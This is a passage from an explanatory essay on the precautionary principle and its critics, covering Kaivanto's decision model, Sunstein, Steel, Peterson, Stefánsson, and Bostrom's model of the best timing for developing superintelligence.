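where ln is the natural logarithm. The cutoff falls, and the regulator becomes stricter, as missed harms become more costly or harm becomes more likely.

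For example, suppose there is a 10% chance of harm and d′ is 1. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the cutoff is ln(9) + 0.5, or about 2.7. The regulator then blocks less than 1% of safe activities, but only about 4% of harmful ones. If a missed harm is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the cutoff falls to about −0.3, and the regulator blocks 90% of harmful activities and 62% of safe ones. In both cases, a regulator using the conventional 5% false-alarm rate would block only 26% of harmful activities.

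### Red, amber and green

As missed harms become even worse, the cutoff falls until almost any score would lead the regulator to block the activity. Waiting for the study is then pointless, because its result would almost never change the decision. Kaivanto calls this a red light and equates it with the weak precautionary principle's instruction not to postpone protection. Under a green light, almost any score would lead the regulator to allow the activity. In the amber zone between them, the evidence can still change the decision, so the regulator waits and monitors.

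With finite costs, the cutoff never falls far enough to make blocking certain, so Kaivanto has to define how close to certain is enough. He plots the share of safe activities that the regulator blocks against the share of harmful activities it blocks. A red light requires a point within a small distance of the graph's top right-hand corner, where the regulator blocks everything. Kaivanto uses a distance of 0.004 as an illustration.

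With d′ at 1, the regulator comes this close when the cutoff is about −2.65, which lets through 0.4% of safe activities and almost no harmful ones. Rearranging the formula gives the cost ratio that produces this cutoff:

M/F = 9 × e^(0.5 + 2.65) ≈ 9 × 23.4 ≈ 210

A red light therefore requires a missed harm to be about 210 times as bad as a false alarm. If d′ is 0.2, the cutoff has to be about −2.7, and the ratio is 9 × e^(0.02 + 0.54), or only about 16. The same method gives the limits for a green light.

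| Discriminability (d′) | Green light if M/F is below | Amber zone | Red light if M/F is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 to 210 | 210 |
| 0.2 | 5 | 5 to 16 | 16 |
| 0 | 9 | None | 9 |

Weaker science makes a red light easier to reach because a weak study provides little reassurance. With d′ at 1, a score of −2.65 is about 23 times as likely from a safe activity as from a harmful one. That score cuts the odds of harm from 1 to 9 down to 1 to 210, so a regulator would still block the activity only if missing a harm were at least 210 times as bad as blocking a safe activity. With d′ at 0.2, the score at the cutoff is only 1.75 times as likely from a safe activity, so the odds fall from 1 to 9 to about 1 to 16. With d′ at 0, the regulator learns nothing from the study, and the decision depends only on the original odds and how bad each mistake would be.

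Weak science makes a green light easier to reach for the same reason. At a cost ratio of three, where a missed harm is three times as bad as a false alarm, the activity is in the amber zone when d′ is 1 but gets a green light when d′ is 0.2. Kaivanto notes that researchers who aren't independent can lower d′ by manipulating the research process. A company that expected a low cost ratio could therefore benefit from weakening the evidence, as could a campaign group that expected a high one. A regulator should ask whether it can improve the studies before treating their weakness as a reason to decide at once.

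The results also depend on the other inputs. Raising the distance from 0.004 to 0.04 lowers the red-light ratios from 210 to about 86 and from 16 to about 13. Kaivanto's formula converts a distance of 0.004 into at most a 0.28% chance that a study would favour the other decision, but this conversion is only approximate, because the chance is about 0.36% in the example with d′ at 1.

Lowering the probability of harm from 10% to 1% has a larger effect, raising the 210 to about 2,300. This gives Kaivanto something like a minimum probability, which varies with the costs and the quality of the science. A one-in-a-million risk could still get a red light if the harm were bad enough.

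A red light does not settle what the regulator should do, either. Kaivanto argues that the regulator must specify a measure before deciding whether precaution is justified, because a wrong decision about a ban has different consequences from a wrong decision about an emissions limit. He would test each measure separately, then choose the one with the largest net benefit among those that get a red light. If none has a positive net benefit, the regulator takes no precaution.

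### The innovation principle and regulatory sandboxes

Kaivanto's green light corresponds to a weak form of the *innovation principle*, which industry groups in the European Union have promoted since 2013. They want the EU to assess and address the effect on innovation whenever it considers a policy or regulation. Some critics see this as an attempt by corporate lobbyists to neutralize the precautionary principle. On a modest reading, though, the innovation principle only requires regulators to count all the losses from false alarms, which Kaivanto's model already does.

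The strong form makes innovation the default. Adam Thierer, an advocate of "permissionless innovation", would allow new technologies unless someone makes a compelling case that they will bring serious harm, and would deal with any problems later. Kaivanto considers the Information Technology & Innovation Foundation's similar position on AI a mirror image of the demand for complete proof of safety. Both treat one kind of mistake as infinitely harmful, so neither allows a trade-off, and no regulator could follow both. The weak forms are compatible because they assign the same finite harms to mistakes and give different answers only when those harms differ.

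Kaivanto uses the amber zone to explain *regulatory sandboxes*, in which a firm tests a product under a regulator's supervision for a limited time, usually about six months. The UK's financial regulator popularized the term in 2016 with a sandbox for financial technology. In 2024 the UK's medicines regulator opened AI Airlock, a sandbox for AI used as a medical device. Kaivanto argues that a sandbox keeps the cost ratio from becoming extreme because it limits how long and how widely people use the product. Meanwhile, the regulator learns more about the costs, and the firm can change its product or business model to avoid a red light.

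But a smaller scale doesn't always change the ratio of harm to benefit. If a diagnostic tool harms one patient in every 1,000 and helps 50, a trial with a tenth of the patients has a tenth of the harm and a tenth of the benefit. The ratio improves only if harm grows faster than benefit as use spreads, or if doctors can repair the damage in a small trial but not across a whole health service.

Kaivanto excludes general-purpose AI models, such as the language models behind chatbots, from his account. A regulator can list the likely harms of a tool that reads X-rays, but a general-purpose model has an open-ended set of uses, and some of its users are careless or malicious. Copies can also run on local machines and cross borders easily. As a result, nobody can list all the possible interventions or estimate their error costs, both of which his account requires. In the abstract of a September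 2025 revision, Kaivanto calls such models "ill-suited for regulatory sandboxing". A sandbox for one specific use of a general-purpose model, such as summarizing patients' records, would still fit his account.

Kaivanto admits that even for narrow products, opposing interest groups will contest the costs, the quality of the science and the closeness threshold. He offers the model as a way to structure the argument and doesn't expect regulators to follow its formula slavishly. People who distrust the science will find it especially hard to agree, because for them d′ is effectively 0 and there is no amber zone. In the example with a 10% chance of harm, a group of such people who think missed harms are 10 times as bad as false alarms would want an immediate ban. A group who think they are 8 times as bad would want no restrictions, and further study wouldn't change either group's mind.

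## Counting what precaution itself forecloses

Kaivanto's formula includes the loss from a false alarm, so a regulator who uses it has to consider what would be lost by taking a precaution. Strong precautionary principles usually leave this loss out. Sunstein (2002) argues in *The Paralyzing Principle* that a strong principle forbids every option once people count the dangers of precaution itself.

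The strong principle he criticizes requires regulation of any scientifically plausible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the regulation is expensive. His argument therefore doesn't rely on far-fetched stories like those in Manson's comparison with Pascal's wager. It runs roughly as follows:

1. A strong principle forbids any step that carries a plausible risk of serious harm.
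2. Allowing a suspect activity carries such a risk.
3. Restricting the activity usually carries one too.
4. Delaying the decision means that the activity either continues or stays blocked in the meantime, so delay carries one risk or the other.
5. A government has to allow, restrict or delay.
6. The principle therefore usually forbids everything the government could do.

Sunstein defines the principle as saying that governments should regulate risky activities, and he leaves out the risks of regulating. Premise 1 goes a little further by including those risks. It would be odd for a principle of caution to exclude deaths just because a regulation caused them.

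### How precaution can cause harm

One of Sunstein's three arguments for premise 3 is that regulation can take away benefits. A government that requires long trials before approving a medicine protects patients from badly tested drugs, but some people die of diseases the medicine would have treated. Similarly, genetically modified crops might damage ecosystems, but they might also provide cheaper and healthier food in poor countries.

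Regulation can also replace one danger with another. A country that bans nuclear power will probably burn more coal, which adds to global warming. Substitutes for asbestos carry their own risks. If the US Navy suspends exercises that may harm marine mammals, its forces may be less prepared for war.

Finally, regulation can itself cause deaths, because it costs money and poorer people tend to be less healthy. Sunstein's example is the Clinton administration's proposal to cut the limit on arsenic in American drinking water from 50 parts per billion to 10. In the worst case, keeping the old limit would kill more than 100 people a year, but the new limit might save as few as six. It would also cost over $200 million a year. Sunstein cites estimates that one person dies for every $7 million, $15 million or $50 million that regulation costs. At those rates, spending $200 million would cause about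 29, 13 or 4 deaths a year. On balance, the stricter limit could therefore prevent 96 deaths a year or cause 23. The Environmental Protection Agency also worried that higher water bills would drive some people to private wells, which contain a lot of arsenic.

Sunstein doesn't endorse any of these estimates, and he admits that researchers dispute the link between regulatory costs and deaths. He only needs the link to be plausible, because a strong principle requires no more than that. This also limits his argument, because a principle that required good evidence might still apply to arsenic but no longer apply to the deaths from higher costs.

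### Why the principle seems to give guidance

Many people think a strong principle tells them what to do, even if it forbids everything. Sunstein argues that this is because they notice only some of the risks. People mind losing what they have more than missing out on a gain, so a drug's side effects trouble them more than the lives it would have saved. Many also believe that nature is basically benign and that danger comes mostly from human interference.

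Plane crashes worry people more than heat waves do because they are easier to call to mind. A frightening outcome can also make people forget how unlikely it is. During the sniper attacks around Washington in October 2002, people took precautions that involved extra driving, and Sunstein thinks some of these probably increased their overall risk. People who concentrate on one problem also tend to miss the side effects of solving it. Some groups exploit these tendencies. Sunstein accuses European farmers of invoking precaution to keep out American competitors who grow genetically modified crops.

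Biases can also make people too careless. Sunstein considers the defence that a precautionary principle draws attention to dangers that short-sighted officials and an unrealistically optimistic public would otherwise neglect. He accepts that this is sometimes true, but replies that environmental interests can be on both sides, as with nuclear power, and that the people who would gain from a new technology are easy to neglect too. For example, he thinks a ban on the insecticide DDT is probably justified in rich countries but likely to do harm in some poor ones, where DDT is the cheapest and most effective way to fight malaria.

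Sunstein's psychological explanation shows how a principle could seem to give guidance when it doesn't. It can't show that a particular fear is mistaken, because people may fear a real danger for bad reasons. In *Cost-Benefit Analysis and the Environment*, Sunstein (2005) writes that the principle "approaches incoherence", but he sees a use for a narrower version when regulators can't assign probabilities.

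### Costs, irreversible costs and paralysis

People who use the paralysis argument often treat three claims as one: that precaution has downsides, that some of these downsides are irreversible, and that the precautionary principle therefore gives no guidance.

Almost everyone accepts that precaution has costs. A rule that requires factories to install filters can be expensive without contradicting itself, and the Rio Declaration's wording already covers only cost-effective measures.

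Some of the losses that precaution causes are also irreversible. If a patient dies while a regulator waits for one more trial, approving the drug later can't undo the death. A government that waits for better data about an epidemic can lose its only chance to contain the disease. So people can't defend delay by saying that it keeps every option open. Economists have formal models for decisions in which both acting and waiting can cause irreversible losses.

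But the principle fails to give guidance only if the harm from a precaution meets the same harm and knowledge conditions as the harm it is meant to prevent. Suppose a new hay fever tablet might cause liver failure. If the regulator delays approval, people sneeze for another two years, which is unpleasant but not serious. A principle triggered by serious harm would therefore rule out immediate approval but not delay. If the drug treats a deadly cancer instead, both approval and delay could cause serious harm, so the principle may rule out both.

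### Steel's consistency and efficiency tests

Steel builds his defence of the principle on this condition. Under his *consistency* test, a version of the principle can't justify a measure that it would also recommend against. Under his *efficiency* test, cheaper measures should be preferred among those that pass.

A minimum standard of evidence doesn't guarantee consistency, since the harm from a precaution may meet it too. Steel also rejects the philosopher Per Sandin's suggestion that a precautionary principle applies only to the danger people are considering. If a surgeon prescribes antibiotics before an operation to prevent infection, Sandin's approach treats the possibility of breeding resistant bacteria as a separate question. Steel replies that there is no good reason to ignore a plausible and serious harm when deciding how surgeons should use antibiotics. Sandin's approach would also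 confirm Sunstein's suspicion that the principle works only when people look at one risk at a time.

The consistency test gives a clear answer on climate change. According to Boyer-Kassem, in *Le principe de précaution est-il bien raisonnable ?*, Steel particularly favours a version that says to phase out or significantly restrict an activity if there is a scientifically plausible way for it to cause a catastrophe. Greenhouse gas emissions meet this condition, since they could severely harm many millions of people, and a carbon tax would restrict emissions. The test is whether the tax could also cause a catastrophe. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews reports Steel's estimate that an effective tax would reduce the world's output in 2050 by 1% to 3.5%. If the economy grew by 2% a year, even a 3.5% loss would delay reaching the same output by only about two years. Steel concludes that the tax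 wouldn't be an economic catastrophe, so this version recommends the tax without also forbidding it.

In his review, Neil Manson objects that Steel never says what makes something a catastrophe or how to compare a health catastrophe with an economic one. Sunstein's figures show why this matters. If the world economy were worth $100 trillion, a 1% loss would be $1 trillion a year. At one death per $15 million lost, that is about 67,000 deaths a year, or two million over 30 years. There are good reasons to doubt this figure. The $15 million estimate comes from debates about American regulation, and a government could give the tax revenue to the poor. But someone who took the figure seriously could say the tax fails the test.

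Steel's favoured version of the precautionary principle recommends phasing out nuclear plants because a reactor accident could be catastrophic. But if the country would burn coal instead, the phase-out could contribute to catastrophic warming, so the same version also recommends against it. The phase-out therefore fails the consistency test. The government can look for another measure, such as stronger containment buildings, which would reduce the danger from accidents without adding any coal. If better emergency cooling reduced that danger just as much for half the price, the efficiency test would favour the cooling.

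Adjusting a precautionary measure is often the best way out of paralysis, because precaution comes in degrees. The OECD's *Understanding and Applying the Precautionary Principle in the Energy Transition* treats precaution as a "continuous variable" and stresses the trade-offs governments make, often without saying so, when they prioritize some risks over others. Steel also warns against using cost comparisons as an excuse for endless delay. For example, a government shouldn't put off both the containment buildings and the cooling because engineers can't yet say exactly which is cheaper.

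If every available measure fails, Steel accepts that the principle can't justify any of them. He gives the example of preventive war. If no version of the principle could consistently recommend invading Iraq in 2003, the principle couldn't justify the invasion. This avoids a contradiction, but a government that has to choose between coal and nuclear power still needs another way to decide.

A government could raise the bar for harm or evidence until only one of the two dangers met it, but to choose the bar sensibly, it would have to compare how bad and how likely each danger is. Sunstein would welcome this, since he wants governments to weigh all the risks, but he would say that the weighing determines the decision, rather than the precautionary principle. Steel's method still differs from ordinary benefit-cost analysis because a government can use it without an exact probability or a price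 for every harm.

### Unequal evidence and unequal records

Another reply to Sunstein is that the two sides rarely have equally good evidence. As with the drought-resistant wheat, a reasonable knowledge condition would exclude many of the speculative harms that people attribute to regulation. But the condition doesn't help with nuclear power, where the evidence is good on both sides.

In the passages that Boyer-Kassem quotes, Steel argues that governments have often responded to environmental problems much too late, at great cost, whereas seriously harmful and unnecessary regulations have been "relatively rare". If so, a rule that favours precaution would correct a mistake that governments tend to make. It could do this even when the two sides looked equally balanced, because the record would suggest that officials were probably underestimating the environmental danger.

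The strength of this argument depends on the measured losses from past precautions, and some of those losses are hard to see. Nobody can identify the patients an abandoned drug would have saved, so their deaths are harder to count than deaths from asbestos. Boyer-Kassem also points out that Steel's record covers health and environmental regulation, so it doesn't show that precaution would work equally well in finance or diplomacy.

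Some researchers study *risk trade-offs*, the new dangers that arise when a government reduces an old one. Steel complains that they look only for harmful side effects of regulation, although some side effects are good. If a city closes a coal plant to limit global warming, its residents also breathe cleaner air. Manson answers that this is a criticism of the researchers, not the method, which seems right. A fair analysis would count both the extra coal burned after a nuclear ban and the cleaner air after a coal ban.

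### Causing harm and failing to prevent it

Some philosophers attack premise 1 by distinguishing acts from omissions. Most people think it is worse to kill someone than to fail to save someone. If a regulator approves a drug that turns out to be poisonous, the drug kills patients, whereas if the regulator delays a good drug, patients die of their disease. On this view the two harms aren't equivalent, so a precautionary principle can reasonably give more weight to the poisoning.

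Steel thinks the distinction between acts and omissions gives the wrong result. When a government regulates to protect people from somebody else's pollution or products, any harm the regulation causes comes from an act, while failing to protect them would be an omission. If acts matter more than omissions, the distinction counts against regulation.

A defender could answer that the government is only stopping a company from doing harm. This is plausible when the company pollutes a river, but less so when it sells a drug. Suppose a bystander is about to throw a rope to a drowning man, and someone holds the bystander back. That person hasn't pushed the man into the water, but it would be strange to say they merely failed to save him. A regulator who stops a willing company from selling an effective drug to a willing patient is in a similar position.

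Even if causing harm is worse than failing to prevent it, the harm we fail to prevent still counts. A regulator who thinks that causing a death is five times as bad as failing to prevent one should still approve a drug that kills one patient for every 100 it saves.

### The proactionary principle

Max More, a philosopher who wants people to use technology to overcome human limits, proposed the *proactionary principle* in response to the drawbacks of precaution. It is based on the idea that people's freedom to innovate is highly valuable, even critical, to humanity. Under this principle, governments should judge risks by the available science instead of popular fears, count the opportunities that a restriction would destroy, and keep any restriction proportionate to the likelihood and size of the harm. Whoever proposes a restriction has to justify it.

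Much of this is ordinary benefit-cost analysis, and someone who favours precaution could accept it. The distinctive part is the burden of proof, which resembles Thierer's permissionless innovation. Placing that burden on those who object avoids paralysis but can allow irreversible harm. Suppose a company wants to release a modified fish into the sea, and biologists can't predict how it will affect other species. Under More's rule, the biologists would have to make their case before the release, even though releasing the fish might be the only way to get the evidence. If the fish wiped out a wild species, nobody could undo it. A default in favour of innovation is much easier to defend when people can reverse their mistakes.

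### The cost of waiting for superintelligence

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom applies this kind of accounting to AI that would far surpass human abilities. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a worldwide ban on developing such AI, argue that if anyone builds it, everyone dies. Bostrom replies that one could equally say that if nobody builds it, everyone dies. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence might be able to cure the diseases and ageing that kill most of them. He therefore compares building it to risky surgery for a fatal illness rather than to Russian roulette, which a person can safely decline to play.

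His simplest model compares building superintelligence now with never building it. Without it, people have an average of 40 years left to live. With it, they would always have the death rate of healthy 20-year-olds, and so live another 1,400 years on average. If *x* is the chance that superintelligence immediately kills everyone, building it increases life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which means whenever *x* is below about 97%. The result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If people gained only 20 extra years, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or about 33%.

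Bostrom then lets people wait while researchers make the technology safer. Waiting is worthwhile as long as the fall in the risk of catastrophe saves more expected years of life than people lose by dying in the meantime. His formula for the best waiting time, which values all future years equally, gives these results:

| Initial risk of catastrophe | Yearly reduction in that risk | Best wait | Risk at launch |
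|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | None | 5% |
| 50% | 1% | None | 50% |
| 50% | 10% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 50% | 50% | 3.9 years | 3% |

The longest waits occur when safety improves at an intermediate rate, because waiting achieves little if it improves very slowly and a short wait is enough if it improves very fast.

This model probably exaggerates the harm of a short delay. It assumes that 2.5% of the population dies each year, but the actual figure is about 0.8% (170,000 deaths a day, or about 62 million a year, in a world of 8 billion), because most people die in old age. If the initial risk is 20% and falls by a tenth each year, using a death rate of 1%, to allow for the ageing of people alive now, lengthens the best wait from about eight months to more than eight years.

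The model also counts only people already alive. If the lives of future generations matter too, human extinction is a much greater loss than the deaths during a delay, and a longer wait is easier to justify. In a preface to an online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom says he set this perspective aside and stresses that other important factors affect the best timing. He also says that waiting as long as 50 years might make sense if medicine were about to slow ageing drastically without superintelligence, but he doesn't estimate how likely such an advance is.

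Bostrom suggests developing the technology quickly and then being ready to pause briefly before using it widely, because researchers will learn the most about safety once they have the actual system to study. He says the models don't by themselves support any particular policy. For example, a badly designed pause could move the work to less scrupulous developers or turn into a permanent ban. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, nevertheless reads the paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he calls "abhorrent" in the present circumstances.

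Under Steel's consistency test, Bostrom's figures make a precautionary principle triggered by millions of deaths very hard to apply to superintelligence, but one triggered only by human extinction could still be used. The first counts against launching superintelligence, which might kill everyone, and also against waiting, since tens of millions of people die each year. The second counts against a launch but allows a short wait, unless the wait exposes humanity to some other threat of extinction.

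### When the cost of acting late multiplies

Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, argue for acting early. They draw on the study of complex systems, such as financial markets and power grids, in which many parts interact and a small failure can spread. They argue that in such systems the costs of delay are "often multiplicative", while those of early intervention are "often linear and additive". They compare this with closing borders in a pandemic, which works much better before the disease has spread, even though governments know less about it then.

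Suppose 100 organizations use an AI tool that may have a dangerous flaw, and that number doubles every month. Repairing the damage would cost €10,000 per organization, while safeguards that prevent it would cost €500,000 a month. After six months, 6,400 organizations use the tool, so the damage could reach €64 million, while the safeguards would have cost €3 million. The safeguards are worth their price if the chance of a flaw is above about 5%. After a year, the damage could reach €4.1 billion and the safeguards would have cost €6 million, so a chance of about 0.15% is enough. Rapid growth therefore allows a regulator to act on much weaker evidence.

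The argument depends on the harm spreading in this way. Kolt and colleagues say that AI systems with few connections to other systems probably pose less severe risks, and that researchers still need to work out suitable thresholds for specific settings. Losses from acting early can multiply too. If a restriction drives developers to a country with weaker rules, or stops a technology whose benefits would have spread as fast as the harm, the loss may be much larger than the cost of compliance.

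The two arguments conflict less than they seem to, partly because they concern different precautions. Kolt and colleagues give the example of requiring extra safeguards after early tests reveal dangerous capabilities. Such a requirement needn't delay a medical breakthrough by much. Bostrom is mainly counting what would be lost by holding back superintelligence altogether, and he also wants developers to test their systems and respond to the results.

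They differ more on timing. Bostrom expects a pause to help most once developers have built the system but haven't yet put it into wide use. Kolt and colleagues warn that by the time people understand what AI systems can do, it may be too late to intervene effectively. Bostrom's plan works best if there is a clear gap between building a system and deploying it, but he acknowledges that there may instead be a series of small advances and releases with no single launch. In that case, the system could already be spreading before researchers knew whether it was safe.

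## Testing whether the rule contradicts itself

Sunstein's paralysis argument depends on facts about the world, because a strong principle forbids every option only if precautions carry dangers of their own. In *Precautions & nature* he calls the strongest versions "incoherent" for this reason. The philosopher Martin Peterson uses the same word for a different problem. In *The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent* (2006), he uses two theorems to argue that no version of the principle can satisfy certain conditions that any reasonable decision rule should meet.

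As Boyer-Kassem points out, Peterson claims that nobody can consistently accept both the precautionary principle and the other conditions, not that the principle contradicts itself or requires conflicting responses to different risks. Peterson gives up the principle, but a theorem of this kind also allows a defender to keep it and reject one of the other conditions. The important question is therefore how serious the drawbacks of each rejection would be.

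### Equal odds of unequal disasters

Peterson calls an outcome "fatal" if it is bad enough to trigger the principle. He assumes only that some outcomes are more likely than others, not that anyone knows exact probabilities, so the percentages below are illustrative.

His first theorem is about a rule that considers only the total chance of a fatal outcome. If one option has a higher total chance than another, the rule rejects it. If the chances are equal, the rule treats the options as equally good. Peterson combines this with a condition he calls *covariance*, which says that an option gets better when a bad outcome becomes less likely and everything else stays the same. Suppose a government has to choose between two plans:

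| | No deaths | 1,000 deaths | 1 million deaths | Total chance of a fatal outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 90% | 9% | 1% | 10% |
| Plan B | 90% | 1% | 9% | 10% |

Under the rule, the plans are equally good because each has a 10% chance of a fatal outcome. But Plan A is Plan B with the odds of the two disasters swapped, so by covariance Plan A is better. The expected number of deaths is about 10,000 under Plan A and 90,000 under Plan B.

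A defender can escape the contradiction by dropping the part of the rule about ties and choosing between equally risky plans on other grounds. But the rest of the rule still leads to terrible choices, such as accepting a 10% chance of a million deaths to avoid a 10.1% chance of 1,000 deaths. A sensible rule has to account for how bad each catastrophe would be, and most people who favour precaution can accept this easily.

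### When benefits can make up for risk

Peterson's second theorem is a greater threat because it uses a much weaker rule, one he thinks every advocate of precaution must accept. Under this rule, called the *difference rule* here, an option loses to another if it is "sufficiently more likely" to lead to a fatal outcome, as long as the two fatal outcomes are equally bad and neither has a negligible probability. Peterson doesn't say how much more likely is sufficient, so suppose it is one percentage point.

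Imagine that doctors have two treatments for a crippling disease:

| | Cured | Still crippled | Dead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old treatment | 10% | 89% | 1% |
| New treatment | 90% | 7% | 3% |

The difference rule rejects the new treatment because its risk of death is two points higher. It would do so even if the old treatment cured nobody. Many patients would choose the new treatment because they think the much better chance of a cure outweighs the extra risk.

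Peterson (2007) expresses this kind of trade-off in his *Archimedean condition*, which he explains with drug side effects in *The precautionary principle should not be used as a basis for decision-making*. If a drug becomes more likely to cause a fever and less likely to cause a mere headache, it gets slightly worse, but some reduction in the risk of death would exactly offset this. Boyer-Kassem gives a numerical version, adapted from Steel. A gamble has a 25% chance each of +10, +5, −5 and −10, so its average is 0. Moving 10 percentage points of probability from +10 to +5 lowers the average by 0.5, and moving 10 points from −10 to −5 raises it back to 0.

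The theorem also uses two better-known conditions. Under *dominance*, an option is no worse than another if it turns out at least as well whatever happens. For example, if a pill is free and has no side effects, taking it is no worse than not taking it, because the patient loses nothing even if it doesn't work. Under *total order*, a decision-maker can rank every pair of options, and the rankings are *transitive*, meaning that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Peterson proves that nobody can consistently accept both of these conditions together with the Archimedean condition and the difference rule.

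### Boyer-Kassem's objections

Boyer-Kassem accepts the proof but rejects several of its premises. He objects, for instance, that the theorem applies only when someone can list the possible outcomes, whereas many writers think precaution matters most when nobody can. He takes examples from Stirling and Gee, such as the damage that chlorofluorocarbons did to the ozone layer and the link between mad cow disease and a fatal brain disease in humans.

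Peterson (2017), in *Yes, The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent*, answers each of the objections. He replies to this one that the theorem assumes nothing about what the decision-maker knows and requires only that the outcomes have some ranking, which she might discover with more information. Boyer-Kassem (2017), in *The Precautionary Principle Has Not Been Shown to Be Incoherent*, accepts this for likelihoods but not for values, since two outcomes may remain impossible to compare however much anyone learns.

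The difference rule wouldn't work much better in cases with unknown outcomes. Before anyone suspected that chlorofluorocarbons could damage the ozone layer, a regulator couldn't have compared the chance of that damage with and without a ban. Stefánsson adds in *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle* that nobody has yet formulated any plausible and precise decision rule for people who know they are missing some possible outcomes.

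Boyer-Kassem also objects that Peterson's rule compares only the most likely fatal outcome of each option. In his example, a nuclear plant is leaking and a repair team can use either of two methods. The percentages here are illustrative:

| What happens in the plant | Chance | Method X | Method Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing explodes | 65% | Leak repaired | Leak repaired |
| The main device explodes | 10% | Leak repaired | Team dies |
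| One of five smaller devices explodes | 5% for each device | Team dies | Leak repaired |

Method X can set off any one of five explosions, each with a 5% chance of killing the team, so it kills them 25% of the time. Method Y kills them only 10% of the time, so Y is clearly safer. Peterson's rule compares the most likely fatal event under each method. If we list the five explosions separately, that event has a 5% chance under X and a 10% chance under Y, so the rule prefers X. If we combine the explosions into one event with a 25% chance, the rule prefers Y.

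Peterson thought combining them described the problem better, and pointed out that some traditional decision rules also depend on how one describes a problem. Boyer-Kassem replied that Peterson never explained what makes a description better. He also noted that the explosions could have different results, in which case it would be unclear which ones to combine.

This objection shows that Peterson stated his rule too broadly, but it does little to defend precaution. Stefánsson answers it by applying the rule only where each option has exactly one fatal outcome, as with the two treatments. A complete precautionary principle would have to cover these simple cases as well as complicated ones. If it implies the difference rule in the simple cases, it has the same problems as the difference rule.

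### Defenders who reject all trade-offs

Boyer-Kassem's most important objection is that no one who accepts Peterson's version of precaution has any reason to accept the Archimedean condition. Peterson introduces the principle by saying that some outcomes are so bad that we should avoid them even if the potential benefit is "enormous". Anyone who believes this already denies that benefits can make up for a higher risk of catastrophe.

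Peterson conceded that the main intuition behind the Archimedean condition is at odds with the precautionary principle. In his rejoinder, Boyer-Kassem concludes that the theorem only shows where precaution departs from cost-benefit analysis. He writes that a defender of the principle who violates the condition is "inconsistent with something she does not adhere to", and he sees nothing wrong with that.

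He is right about the logic, but a defender who avoids the contradiction this way must refuse the new treatment however many people it would cure. Stefánsson considers such views too implausible to deserve serious discussion, and quotes Steel's remark that defenders of the principle often dismiss absolutist readings as "unfair distortions". He also points out that most people support AI research even if they know it could raise the risk of a catastrophe, because it promises benefits such as fewer road deaths and more accurate diagnoses. Defenders who agree with most people about such cases need a rule that allows some trade-offs.

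### Whether the compensation has to be exact

Steel accepts some trade-offs and admits that his version of the principle implies the difference rule. But he objects to the word "precisely" in the Archimedean condition. Suppose a regulator can describe outcomes only as excellent, good, poor or catastrophic, and evidence only as strong, some, minimal or merely possible. Steel argues that she could only say arbitrarily how much more evidence of an excellent outcome exactly makes up for a given increase in the evidence of a catastrophe.

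Boyer-Kassem has a similar worry about values. He thinks it may be unfair to balance an economic gain in one place against deaths in another, so a theory of precaution shouldn't assume that people can compare every kind of outcome.

Stefánsson avoids Steel's objection by requiring only that a benefit can *at least* make up for some increase in risk. For example, a patient can be confident that a new treatment is at least as good as the old one without knowing which cure rate would make the two treatments equally good.

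Stefánsson thinks his weaker condition can also hold when values are *incommensurable*, meaning that people can't measure them on a common scale. Suppose we score a person's pleasure and freedom from 1 to 10. There may be no answer to whether a life with 4 of pleasure and 6 of freedom is better than one with 6 of pleasure and 4 of freedom. But a life with 10 of pleasure and 2 of freedom could still be at least as good as one with 2 of pleasure and 3 of freedom. He admits that this won't persuade people who think no benefit can ever make up for a higher risk of catastrophe.

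Even with the weaker condition, he can prove that the difference rule conflicts with transitivity. The proof works by adding up small steps. Suppose there are four treatments for the crippling disease:

| Treatment | Cured | Dead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1.0% |
| 2 | 35% | 1.4% |
| 3 | 60% | 1.8% |
| 4 | 85% | 2.2% |

Each treatment is only 0.4 points more dangerous than the one before, so no single step makes a treatment worse under the difference rule. If the extra cures make up for the extra deaths each time, each treatment is at least as good as the one before, and by transitivity Treatment 4 is at least as good as Treatment 1. But Treatment 4 is 1.2 points more dangerous than Treatment 1, so it is worse under the difference rule.

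A hospital that kept the difference rule and gave up transitivity could switch from Treatment 1 to Treatment 4 one step at a time, then pay to switch back to Treatment 1 and start again. The risk of losing money this way is a standard argument for transitivity, which few philosophers reject.

The proof also assumes that someone can always raise the risk enough for the difference rule to apply, unless the catastrophe is already almost certain. This is hard to deny, because the rule would be pointless if no option were ever sufficiently more dangerous than another.

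### Setting a ceiling on risk

A defender could stop the sequence of treatments by setting a ceiling on risk. Under a *threshold rule* with a 2% ceiling, any option with a risk of catastrophe above 2% ranks below every option at or under the ceiling. The hospital could then use Treatment 3 but never Treatment 4, however many people Treatment 4 cured. Stefánsson shows that this rule is compatible with transitivity and with trade-offs below the ceiling.

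The threshold rule doesn't imply the difference rule. If one option has a 3% risk and another has a 10% risk, only the difference rule forbids choosing the riskier one. If the risks are 1.9% and 2.1%, only the threshold rule does. Peterson was therefore wrong to think that every advocate of precaution has to accept the difference rule.

But the threshold rule can permit each part of a policy and forbid the whole. Suppose farmers use two old pesticides, each with a 0.5% chance of causing an environmental catastrophe. A company offers a replacement for each that produces much bigger harvests but has a 1.5% chance of causing the catastrophe. If the risks are independent, replacing one pesticide brings the total risk to just under 2%, which is below the ceiling. Replacing both brings it to about 3%, which is above it. A ministry that judged each replacement separately would approve both and exceed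 its own ceiling.

Stefánsson thinks a good rule for public policy shouldn't do this. He proposes a condition called *sub-alternative dominance*, under which one option is at least as good as another if each of its parts is at least as good as the matching part of the other. For example, someone who would rather live in Boston than Miami in every season should prefer to live in Boston all year. The condition doesn't apply when the parts affect each other. If each pesticide were harmless by itself but the two were poisonous when mixed, the ministry could reasonably approve either one but refuse the pair.

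Stefánsson concedes that a mismatch between the parts and the whole is not an inconsistency in most senses of the word. His complaint is mostly practical. A ministry using the threshold rule can't safely judge pesticides one at a time as farmers apply to use them. It would have to consider together all the pesticides it might ever approve.

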